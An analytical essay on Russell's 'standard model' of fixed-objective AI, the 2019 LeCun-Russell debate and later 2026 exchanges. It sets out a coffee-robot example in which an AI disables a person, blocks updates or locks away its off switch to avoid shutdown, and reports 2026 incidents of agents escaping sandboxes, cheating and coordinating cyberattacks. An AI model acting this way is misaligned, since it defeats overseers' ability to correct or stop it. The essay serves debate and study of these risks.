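# Does the "standard model" of fixed-objective AI misdescribe how engineers work?

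## The standard model of AI and the Midas problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "standard model" for the usual way of designing artificial intelligence, in which people give a machine an objective and leave it to work out how to achieve it. More than 1,300 universities use the AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, according to its publisher. Russell argues that the standard model is a mistake because people cannot say completely what they want, so a powerful machine that carries out what they did say may do them great harm. King Midas made the same error when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his daughter. Critics reply that no competent engineer works this way, because engineering teams revise their objectives, constraints and tests all the time.

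### What Russell means by the standard model

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea behind the standard model from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed in the twentieth century that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions (for example, whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C) acts as if maximizing the expected value of some numerical utility. Early AI researchers adopted this as their notion of intelligence, calling a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines, unlike people, have no objectives of their own, so somebody has to supply them. Russell describes this approach in *Human Compatible* (2019): "we build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go."

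An objective in this sense is a quantity that a system's program or training maximizes or minimizes. It has a different name in each branch of the field.

- In search, it is a cost function. Designers give the program a cost for every action and a test for having reached the goal, and the program finds the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. Satellite navigation finds routes this way.
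- In reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more, it is a reward function. Designers also choose a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The system learns a rule of behaviour that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step.
- In statistics, it is a loss function, which puts a number on each error of prediction. The fitting procedure looks for the model with the lowest expected loss.

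Control engineers do much the same when they design systems for jumbo jets or insulin pumps. They use a cost function that measures how far the system deviates from the behaviour they want.

Russell words the definition in different ways. In the 2022 essay the machine optimizes a "fixed, known objective", while in his lecture slides it optimizes an "exogenously specified objective", meaning one that comes from outside the machine. The second wording allows people to change the objective as often as they like, but the first, on the plainest reading of "fixed", does not.

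His evidence that the model is standard comes mostly from AI methods. In a 2020 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he said that the search algorithms in his own textbook all assume an exactly known goal and cost, and that the mathematical models behind reinforcement learning all assume an exactly known reward. The fourth edition of that textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the standard model as having been a useful guide but "probably not the right model in the long run". This is good evidence about what the algorithms assume, but much weaker evidence about what engineers do between runs.

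Russell adds that in two of the most popular forms of reinforcement learning, the reward shapes the system during training, but the trained system contains no representation of its objective. The system therefore cannot check whether its objective was the right one, and engineers cannot edit the objective directly. Any correction has to start with people, who must change the reward and train the system again.

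### The Midas argument

Engineers can seldom measure what they want, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as clicks for interest. Russell's favourite case is the social media feed that maximizes clicks. An algorithm could get more clicks by finding items that people like, or by shifting people towards tastes that are easier to predict. In *Human Compatible*, he states flatly that the feeds changed people's tastes in this way, and he blames them for political extremism. He was more careful with 80,000 Hours, where he called his account "totally hypothetical" because he had not seen the code that Facebook or Google runs. The case illustrates how a proxy objective could go wrong, but showing that one did would require evidence from outside his argument.

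Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article drawn from the book, gives the premises of the general argument most compactly. They are as follows, with steps added from his other texts.

1. A machine of the standard kind chooses the actions that best achieve the objective people gave it, and gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out.
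2. Outside games and laboratories, people cannot state an objective completely and correctly.
3. The more capable the machine, the further it can push the world towards the stated objective at the expense of what people left out.
4. Once such a machine acts on a global scale with superhuman ability, people can neither anticipate the harms nor prevent them.
5. Therefore a sufficiently capable machine of the standard kind will bring about an outcome that people did not want and cannot undo.

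Few engineers would dispute the premise that objectives are incomplete; they revise them because the first attempt is usually wrong. The conclusion that the harms would be catastrophic depends on the claim that people cannot prevent them. Without that claim, it follows only that machines will sometimes do unwelcome things until somebody corrects them.

Russell likes to remark that in every story about three wishes, the third wish undoes the first two, which is possible only because the wisher still has one left.

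### Wiener's condition

Russell traces the argument to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) when programs that learned to play checkers had begun to beat their programmers. His warning applies if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". We cannot interfere, he explains, because the machine works so quickly, and its effects are so hard to reverse, that it has finished before we have the information we would need to step in. In that case, he concludes, we had better make sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

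When Russell quotes Wiener's sentence in *Human Compatible*, he keeps the condition that we "cannot interfere effectively" but replaces Wiener's reasons for it (speed, irrevocability and missing data) with an ellipsis. He then substitutes a different condition, that the machine is "more intelligent than us". If we put the wrong objective into such a machine, it will achieve the objective, "and we lose". This version requires an argument that a more intelligent machine could stop us from correcting it, which Russell gives in the magazine article. He argues that any machine pursuing an objective will fail at it if someone switches the machine off, so a superintelligent one would already have taken steps to prevent that.

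Wiener's own worry does not depend on such resistance. He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing prevented the owner from stopping, but the power to change a machine's course is no use without the information that it needs changing. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but he falls because he gets no feedback from them about where his limbs are.

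He also retells "The Monkey's Paw", a story about a talisman that grants wishes. A man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. He then wishes for his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. His last wish sends the ghost away, but his son is still dead. Correcting some mistakes stops the harm but doesn't restore what was lost.

Wiener anticipated the engineers' reply that they correct their machines. He opens by rejecting the popular belief that a man-made machine must always remain "open to human interference and to a change in policy". He says that machines are in theory subject to human criticism, but that the criticism may come long after it is relevant, as when a driver reacts too slowly and the car has already hit the wall. His argument therefore depended on failed correction from the start. Engineers who give this reply are denying the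 argument's central condition, which is a valid objection provided that they can correct the machines in question in time.

### Three senses of "fixed"

The word "fixed" can mean at least three things when someone applies it to an objective.

- Constant during one training run: the formula for the reward or the loss is the same at the last step as at the first.
- Constant in deployment: while people are using the finished system, all its decisions answer to the same formula.
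- Never revised: nobody replaces the formula after seeing what came of it.

Learning does not by itself make an objective less fixed. The game-playing machines that Wiener describes stopped from time to time to recalculate how much weight to give to captured pieces, mobility and so on, based on which weights were associated with won games. This changed their strategy a good deal, but their objective was still to win.

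A route-finding program shows how an objective can be fixed in one sense but not in another. Suppose a navigation company scores every route by its estimated minutes. Each weekend it fits the estimates to the past week's trips, using the same measure of error throughout the fit. For the next seven days, the program answers every query with the lowest-scoring route. In the first week it sends the morning traffic past a school, because that route takes 11 minutes and the main road takes 14. Parents complain, and on Monday the engineers add a 5-minute penalty for using the school's street in the morning. The school route now scores 16, so the cars go back to the main road. The week after, the engineers may have to add another penalty, because the main road runs past a hospital.

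This objective is fixed during each run and in deployment, although the company revises it every week. The program takes no part in the revision and keeps minimizing minutes until it is replaced, whatever the parents have said. Revision is also easy here for reasons that have little to do with the engineers' skill: the people affected could see the problem and complained within days, the damage was confined to a few streets, and nothing in the program prevented its replacement. Even so, the revision comes too late to help any child hit by a car in the first week.

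Russell accepts that the standard model did well in conditions like these. AI and Faith, a group that discusses AI from religious standpoints, quotes him as saying that it "worked well when the machines were stupid" and had a limited scope of action.

### Russell's dividing line

Weekly revision may not be enough to put a machine outside the standard model. Russell's criterion is whether the machine receives information about people's preferences at run-time, while the finished system is acting.

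He says that uncertainty alone does not cross it. Suppose the navigation program has no data on whether a particular driver minds paying tolls. The toll road takes 20 minutes and the free road takes 30. Half of all drivers do not mind the toll, and the other half dislike it as much as 16 extra minutes of driving. On average, the toll road is then equivalent to 20 + 8 = 28 minutes, which is less than 30, so the program sends everyone along it. A program with a fixed penalty of 8 minutes per toll would do the same. As long as no further evidence can arrive, an uncertain objective is equivalent to a definite one, the average.

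If the program can ask drivers whether they mind the toll, those who don't take the toll road at a cost of 20 minutes, the others take the free road at 30, and the average cost per trip falls by 3 minutes, from 28 to 25. A program with the fixed charge has no use for the answer. Russell's proposed replacement for the standard model, a family of mathematical models called assistance games, builds on this difference.

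By this test, the company that revises its formula every Monday still follows the standard model. The engineers learned what the parents wanted, but the program received only a finished formula. The fact that engineers revise objectives therefore does not refute Russell's description on his own terms.

Systems fit the standard model to different degrees, though. Russell told 80,000 Hours that a frequent-flyer site that asks for a seat preference is already learning about its user at run-time, and that "lots of systems" do the same. Two years later he wrote that the standard model covers "almost all current AI systems". Both claims can be true only if learning a preference from a short menu does little to take a system out of the standard model. That is probably the right reading, since a site that learns "aisle" or "window" still treats everything its designers left off the form as settled.

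### The objection from practice

The objection is strongest when the objector grants Russell's point about algorithms. An engineer may say that every run has a definite objective, but that nobody ever relied on that objective being right. Engineers treat it as a draft and use it alongside constraints, tests, trial releases to a few users and an older version they can restore. They rely on the revision loop, in which people observe a system, change its objective, constraints or tests, and run it again.

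On this view, most errors turn up while they are still easy to correct. Russell himself describes a simulation by Karl Sims, who wanted to evolve creatures that could run and rewarded them for the speed of their centre of mass. As Russell remembers it, the simulation produced enormously tall trees that fell over. Nobody was harmed, and anyone who saw the result would know that the measure needed changing.

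Safety need not lag behind as systems grow. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that a big aircraft picked at random from all possible designs would be no safer than a small one, but the aircraft people actually built became bigger and safer together because the same design process improved both. He also cited Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's research centre, who expected AI to develop gradually enough for researchers to fix problems and their underlying causes as they appeared. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had made a similar argument to Russell more bluntly in an online exchange.

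A company that watches its users and changes its formula every week already does, as a whole, what Russell wants the machine to do. It starts out unsure of what people want, gathers evidence and accepts correction. Russell anticipated this reply, predicting that within a few years everyone would claim never to have believed in fixed objectives. His prediction doesn't settle whether they ever did, because people would make that claim whether they had quietly changed their minds or were describing their jobs accurately.

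Whether the description is false depends on what "fixed" means. If it means never revised, a single team that revises its objectives is a counterexample, and it is more interesting to know how many teams do this, how often, and on what evidence. If it means constant while the system acts, the description may well be true even of teams that revise their objectives every week.

If the standard model misdescribes how engineers work, the Midas argument fails only if engineers' revisions defeat its premise that people cannot prevent the harm. For revision to prevent the harm, the tests have to measure what the objective left out, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, and the people who notice must still be able and willing to make the change. Russell doubts the willingness even for present systems. He says the social media companies saw the damage and "changed the metrics a little bit".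 Wiener's factory owner was willing and could have changed his target on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that the bottles were not selling.

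## The 2019 exchange between Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell

Russell and LeCun argued over fixed objectives in September 2019, in the comments under a Facebook post. In the post LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, shared *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he had written with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. LeCun and Zador argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, but orangutans are also highly intelligent and live mostly alone. LeCun and Zador write that AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed a survival instinct, and its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

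That phrase is a fair summary of the standard model. LeCun and Zador meant it to be reassuring, but Russell thinks the goals we set are the source of the problem.

Elliot Olds, a commenter, told LeCun that he had never addressed the main worry. He argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown and seek power, because both would help it make money. Nobody has to build in a drive for survival or dominance, since both help achieve almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, is a transcript of the argument that followed.

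### The coffee robot

Russell restated Olds's point mathematically. He described a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities and earns known rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing that button, even though the model includes no hatred or survival instinct. Russell said nobody could answer this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

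Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, asked LeCun for his response. LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and anyone can turn it off.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms in it.
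3. They would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding new terms later, when the machine behaved badly in a way nobody had foreseen.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and it would be vulnerable to physical attack.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would beat it given similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

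LeCun's promise to add terms to the robot's objective later is an example of the revision loop. He said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them idiotic objectives.

Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and that the chance of switch-off is 0.01. The robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables them. Russell's observation is correct for any chance of switch-off above zero, provided that disabling the person carries no penalty. If LeCun's safeguard term adds a penalty of, say, 0.05, the value of disabling the person falls to 0.95, and the robot does better to leave them alone.

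| Case | Leave the person alone | Disable the person | Block the switch another way | Highest-scoring action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 0.01 chance of switch-off | 0.99 | 1 | not possible | Disable |
| Penalty of 0.05, 0.01 chance | 0.99 | 0.95 | not possible | Leave alone |
| Penalty of 0.05, 0.10 chance | 0.90 | 0.95 | not possible | Disable |
| Penalty of 0.05, 0.01 chance, second method carries no penalty | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 | Block the switch |

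The penalty works only while it is larger than the chance of switch-off multiplied by the value of the task. A designer who picks 0.05 is in effect assuming that people will want to stop the robot less than one time in twenty. A much larger penalty, or an outright ban, would remove the need for that assumption, but it would not prevent the case in the last row, where the robot might lock the door to the room with the switch. The designer would have to think of that and penalize it separately.

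LeCun's third reply covers this case, since the designer can add the missing term after seeing the locked door. But a robot that can plan around a switch can also plan around an update. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the owner will replace the coffee objective. As with the switch, under the robot's current objective, allowing the update is worth 0.99 and preventing it is worth 1. LeCun's method of adding terms therefore needs something to stop the robot from blocking updates. He did not explain in the thread what that would be, beyond remarking that people can physically modify a machine's firmware.

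LeCun's first reply is right about a single errand, because the robot has no reward left to protect after delivery, but it fails for a standing order. Suppose the robot has to fetch coffee on 100 mornings, with a 1% chance each morning that the person switches it off for good before it delivers. It can expect to deliver about 63 coffees if it leaves the person alone, and 100 if it disables them at the start. To deter the robot, the penalty for disabling the person would have to be worth more than 37 coffees.

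Zador objected to the example on different grounds, saying that killing people is risky because they retaliate, so it would rarely be the best plan. He is right that the answer depends on the surroundings. If attacking the person carried a 2% risk of losing the coffee, attacking would be worth 0.98, and the robot would do better to risk being switched off. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem and then complained about the answer. Zador answered that 642 and −638 solve the problem of finding two numbers that add up to 4, but they are not a natural choice.

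However, Zador had also suggested that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Zador had shown that the robot need not be violent, but the force field still belongs in the last row of the table.

Alex Turner, who had spent that summer trying to prove a mathematical version of instrumental convergence, later criticized the whole thread as badly confused. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and he thought LeCun and Zador made some good points, especially that people choose the machine's objective, so someone has to explain why that objective would reward seeking power. But he thought nobody in the debate saw that they should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that training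 will produce power-seeking, given the environment and our beliefs about the objectives a machine might have.

The coffee robot example supports Turner's point. Russell described an objective for which disabling the person is the robot's best option, LeCun described one for which it is not, and both were right. Neither had any evidence about how often real designers would set the penalty high enough and leave the robot no other way to block the switch.

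### Brakes

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

Brakes are a better safeguard than a penalty term, though, because a driver can use them against any hazard, including one the car's designers never imagined, whereas a penalty applies only to behaviour that somebody wrote down. In this respect, brakes are more like the off switch. A car gains nothing from disabling its brakes, but Russell's point is that the robot does gain from disabling the person who can stop it.

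The history of transport supports LeCun's case better when he uses it to argue that people learn from accidents. He reminded Russell that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. In a later statement, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he predicted that AI safety would be "a process of iterative refinement". He said that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but would not wipe out humanity. This claim is more modest than the one about brakes. LeCun concedes here that competent people will build machines with dangerous faults, and his argument depends on those faults being small enough for humanity to survive.

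Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, took a position between the two men. She thought it would be odd to build a coffee robot capable of killing without giving it the guidelines and priorities to understand that coffee is not worth a life. She accepted that aligning machines with human values was still a research challenge, but asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned. Richard Mallah, another commenter, answered that there are too many caveats to write each of them into an objective, and that companies have a strong incentive to sell AI before they have got it right.

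Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He told Rossi to check the textbook, where the objective is fixed and known, and he gave examples from outside it. One was his usual case, the social media companies that maximized "clickthroughs". Another was Google, which trained its photo-labelling system to minimize total error. The system labelled Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, and his friend as gorillas. Total error counts all mistakes equally, so this one counted no more than confusing two breeds of dog. None of these companies set out to insult or manipulate anybody, so the examples do answer Rossi's question. People build misaligned machines because they don't see at the time what they have left out of the objective.

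### Facebook's clickthroughs

LeCun then called for "a mechanism through which objectives can be changed quickly when issues surface". He wrote that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured content shared by friends over content direct from publishers. LeCun had inside knowledge of the company, but also a reason to describe its corrections favourably.

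Russell replied that this "makes my point for me", since Facebook had stopped optimizing for clickthroughs because they were the wrong objective. LeCun had said that people would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a super-powerful machine. Russell answered that Facebook's platform was not especially clever, but it was super-powerful because so many people spent so much time on it, and Facebook had still "put the wrong objective function into it".

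The case damages LeCun's argument from stupidity. LeCun was talking about superintelligent machines with no safeguard terms, and Russell paraphrased him loosely. But Facebook's engineers were competent, and they still chose an objective that they later had to abandon, when a large part of the world was using the product.

However, Russell claims more than the case can prove. Any correction implies an earlier mistake, so every example of engineers revising an objective would count in his favour, and so would every example of their failing to revise one. Such examples therefore cannot show whether revision works. To judge that, we would need to know how long the mistake lasted, what harm it did, and whether the new objective was better. The thread has almost nothing on these points. We cannot tell from "several years ago" when Facebook noticed the problem, and what happened to its feed afterwards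 is a separate question.

The correction therefore shows that Facebook revised its objective, which refutes the standard model only if "fixed" means never revised. Russell acknowledged that the company was, fortunately, able to reset the objective, and added that "one has to assume" the platform was still optimizing a fixed one. That assumption is reasonable if "fixed" means constant until the engineers next change it, but he offered no evidence for it.

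He also said that "we cannot switch it off", because the platform belongs to a corporation that maximizes profit. The "we" here is the public. Facebook could switch off its feed or change its objective at any time, but the people who used it could not. So a company can have a working revision loop that is not available to the people harmed by its mistakes.

LeCun thought that this had nothing to do with AI. He argued that parents correct their children, and that societies have used laws for millennia to correct people, governments and companies. Machines should be easier to correct, since we can change them directly. Russell answered with the example of fossil fuel companies, which began planning for global warming five decades earlier and fought successfully to keep burning carbon, though nobody designed them to be a threat to humanity. He also observed that pollution is fairly easy to measure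 and tax, while the harm from manipulating people's preferences is very hard to assess. This is a more serious problem for the revision loop than his "QED", because engineers can correct only what they can detect.

### What both might accept

Near the end of the thread, LeCun called the Facebook story unremarkable and proposed four points on which he and Russell perhaps agreed:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
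- Objectives must therefore be updatable.
- People must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children, without reprogramming the machine.

LeCun suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that had a bad objective nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity's existence. The transcript contains no answer from Russell.

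LeCun concedes a good deal here. His first point is Russell's premise that people cannot state their objectives completely. His last point comes close to Russell's remedy, because a machine that people can train by interacting with it is receiving information about their preferences at run-time. LeCun had said earlier in the thread that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective for this reason. But the resemblance is limited. He speaks of "minor aspects", and he doesn't say whether the machine would treat a person's teaching as evidence about what it ought to do or as interference with what it was already doing. If it treated teaching as interference, it would have reason to avoid its teacher, as the coffee robot would.

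Bengio doubted that there would always be time to update an objective once bad effects had emerged. When agents were weak, he wrote, a mistake in their objectives did limited and local damage. As they become more powerful, they can exploit gaps in an objective more easily, and each gap does more damage. This "does not leave much time and warning to react". The objection is essentially Wiener's, and it applies even if the machine does not resist correction. If a team always takes six weeks to notice and fix an error, the damage from those six weeks will grow with the reach of its system, so the team has to work faster to keep the same level of safety.

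LeCun suggested that if people could build AI systems clever enough to foil their attempts at setting objectives, they could also build equally clever systems to set the objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network (the generator) produces outputs such as fake photographs, and a second (the discriminator) learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's judgement serves as the generator's objective.

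Bengio, in whose laboratory these networks were invented, replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers stop updating the discriminator but keep training the generator against it, the generator ends up producing only the kind of output that the frozen discriminator scores highest. The example gives some support to both sides, because it shows that a learned objective can work if it is updated along with the system it evaluates, but that the system will exploit it once the updates stop.

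Bengio thought LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people could fix the problem, whereas Russell would not accept even the remaining existential risk. If Bengio was right, two people could agree on all the facts about revision and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

### Whether trained systems pursue their objectives

LeCun also argued that nothing like the coffee robot existed. He wrote that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained each system in advance to optimize an objective, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it could not spontaneously deviate from its original behaviour. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell had already objected that a wrong objective would be a bigger problem in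 a future system that was better at achieving it, and that we can see this without knowing how the system would work.

LeCun's statement was mostly right about AI in 2019. A trained photo classifier turns pixels into labels without using the loss function it was trained with. Russell himself says much the same about popular forms of reinforcement learning. But the statement doesn't hold for route planners, which search for the route that best meets their objective each time someone requests one, or for game-playing programs, which LeCun did mention as an exception.

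The statement defends LeCun's position against the coffee robot example, because a system that never consults its objective will not work out that a person stands in the way of achieving it. The statement does not address the clickthrough example. If the training objective was wrong, the resulting behaviour will be wrong too, whether or not the finished system represents any goal.

It also weakens his claim that machines will be much easier to control than people because engineers can "directly modify their intrinsic objective function". He was speaking of future autonomous systems, but the trained systems he described as typical of 2019 had no such function inside them, so engineers could correct them only by retraining.

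The agents of 2026 are different. They are large language models, like those behind chatbots, that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. According to Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning correctly, completing tasks with tools and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. Rewards stop when training ends, but the system "keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming". It performs an approximate search for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and this search improves with model size and training time.

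Bengio offers this as a hypothesis about the cause of several serious incidents in 2026, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks. He says that words like "seek" are shorthand for how the systems behave and imply nothing about consciousness. If he is right, LeCun is still correct that the finished agent never receives the reward used in training. But LeCun's conclusion that a trained system cannot depart from its original behaviour does not hold for an agent that finds its own way out of a test environment.

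LeCun was unimpressed by the incidents when he discussed them with the journalist Emily Forlini in October 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), her article, gives as an example the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun said. He blamed the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He said the incidents were totally preventable and that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

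LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But a machine that does exactly what people asked, with results they did not want, is a fair description of the Midas problem. OpenAI had also included a brake, the sandbox, and it failed. In 2019 LeCun did not expect such failures because they would require incompetence, but by 2026 he was using that incompetence to explain failures that had happened.

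### The 2026 exchange over goals

LeCun and Bengio returned to the subject in February 2026, this time as opponents. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio argued that AI systems should make predictions without having any goals, like an idealized scientist, because goals could bias them in dangerous ways. LeCun replied in a social media post, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reprints, that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he thought this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted engineers to give AI systems goals and design them so that they "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them".

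LeCun, a leading critic of Russell's description, was recommending the standard model, the design that Russell calls a mistake, as a safety measure. He adds that the goals must include safety guardrails, which the system must obey by construction. In the coffee example, an absolute ban on disabling the person would replace the penalty of 0.05 and would hold however likely the switch-off is. The robot could still lock the door unless its designers had banned that as well. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, LeCun said that the alignment of a machine's morality would depend on how humans define the goals and guardrails.

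He is also trying to build such machines. He left Meta (formerly Facebook) in late 2025 and started a company called AMI Labs. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), it is developing systems that predict what will happen next and use those predictions to choose the best actions. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he said at the Delhi summit that agentic systems cannot exist without predicting the consequences of their actions, and that language models cannot do this. The incidents later that year make this hard to accept unless "agentic" is defined very strictly. If AMI Labs succeeds, though, its systems will pursue objectives at run-time in the way he said the systems of 2019 did not, and the coffee robot will be a better model of them than of the systems he was defending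 then.

In June, Bengio and 15 co-authors made the formal case for his side in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They argue that training a system on the outcomes of its actions risks "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that its designers never specified. They would instead train a predictor to estimate how probable a statement is, given other statements. Such a system could honestly predict what an agent would do and what the consequences would be, without choosing its own outputs to cause any particular result.

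The disagreement is partly about what "objective" means. Bengio's predictor has an objective in the sense that its training minimizes prediction error, so it is not a counterexample to LeCun's claim that useful systems need one. Bengio wants to remove a different kind of objective, a goal that the finished system pursues in the world.

The more practical objection is that companies want agents, and an agent has to pursue something. Bengio accepted this in an interview with Wiblin and said he could have communicated the idea better. He proposed that, in the short term, a predictor could serve as a guardrail around an untrusted agent. Before the agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action will cause various kinds of harm, which is enough to decide whether to block it.

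This brings him closer to LeCun, whose guardrails would also need some way to recognize a forbidden action. People would still have to decide which harms the predictor should predict and how high a probability is too high. A predictor of injuries would stop the robot from pressing the button that disables the person, but it would let the robot lock the door to the switch unless somebody had counted losing access to the switch as a harm.

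## What reviewers of Human Compatible and other sceptics objected, and the replies

*Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, a few weeks after the Facebook thread. LeCun had argued mostly about the competence of engineers. The book's reviewers were more interested in whether Russell's standard model describes the opinions of AI researchers, the algorithms they write, or the trained machines.

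### Whether the model is standard

In a review of *Human Compatible* on his blog, Peter McCluskey (2020) was unsure "how standard that model is". He knew of no expert consensus in its favour. People seemed to use it because it is a simple way to talk about goals in the abstract, and few were defending it against Russell. McCluskey could not tell whether Russell thought anyone was.

A commenter granted all this in reply. No researcher claims that we should write down an objective that captures our goal with certainty, but the commenter argued that nearly all the algorithms researchers produce need some specification of the goal. In the commenter's view, the model is standard because the work fits it, though nobody decided that it should. The commenter knew of one exception, human-robot interaction, where researchers had already struggled with objectives that are hard to write down.

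The commenter was very probably Rohin Shah. In the slides *The Problem of AI Alignment*, Shah describes AI research as figuring out "how to meet a specification" and illustrates this with nearly the same list of methods. Shah's 2019 newsletter on Russell's book also says that the vast majority of AI research assumes a definite, known objective.

In supervised learning, one of the methods in Shah's slides, people give the program examples with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "dog" or "wolf", and it learns to label new ones. Nobody writes a definition of a dog, and the loss function only measures the program's mistakes, so most of the specification is in the labels. An engineer whose program mistakes wolves for dogs will often add more photographs of wolves and leave the loss function alone. A team can therefore keep the same loss function for years while changing what it asks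 of the program every week, and anyone who counts only revised loss functions will underestimate how much engineers revise the specification.

Russell makes a stronger claim than the commenter. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2022), he extends the standard model to operations research and economics. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), he said there is "no discussion in statistics of what the loss function should be".

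Russell's claim is too strong. Suppose five trips take 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 minutes. The single estimate with the smallest total squared error is the mean, 20 minutes, while the one with the smallest total absolute error is the median, 10 minutes. Statisticians have long argued about which measure to use, because squared error gives the 60-minute trip much more weight. The claim is easier to defend if Russell means that nothing in the fitting procedure can show statisticians that they chose the wrong measure.

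People can accept Russell's description without sharing his fears. Shah guessed in August 2019 that there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not drive humanity extinct by working against it, even without extra effort from the people most worried about that. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually, a possibility Wiblin had mentioned to Russell.

In an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Shah defended leaving unfair AI systems in use while engineers fix them, because he thought their benefits outweighed the unfairness. That defence covers only faults that somebody has noticed. His interviewer, Asya Bergal, then asked about failures that nobody recognizes, where developers go on to deploy a bigger system with the same fault.

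### Waiting for a concrete design

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) also accepted the description, writing that AI usually uses simple fixed objectives, "like the way a GPS tries to minimize travel time". He objected that Russell presents giving them up as a modest request, when it would require the whole field to build machines that infer everyone's preferences about everything from all the data on what people have ever done, and then to base every automated decision on those preferences.

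Hanson did not think Russell had made nearly a good enough case for this. He wrote that people had almost always waited until they had a fairly concrete idea of a system's design before working out how to prevent particular failures, and he saw no reason to do otherwise with AI.

In his book, Russell answers that nobody would say it was too soon to worry if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. When to start depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as when the danger arrives. Hanson replied that astronomers would know what was coming, whereas Russell could say only that some sort of "thing" would "interact" with us in some way. He thought Russell's warning was more like warning people about nuclear weapons in 1500.

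The proof about the coffee robot holds whatever the machine is made of, but it doesn't show an engineer which switch to protect, or how. Hanson is right that engineers usually can't learn this until there is a design. But he and Russell both wrote as though there was plenty of time (Russell estimated that superintelligence was about eighty years away), and developers have since built agents that have broken out of specific test environments in specific ways. By Hanson's own rule, it is now time to work on those failures.

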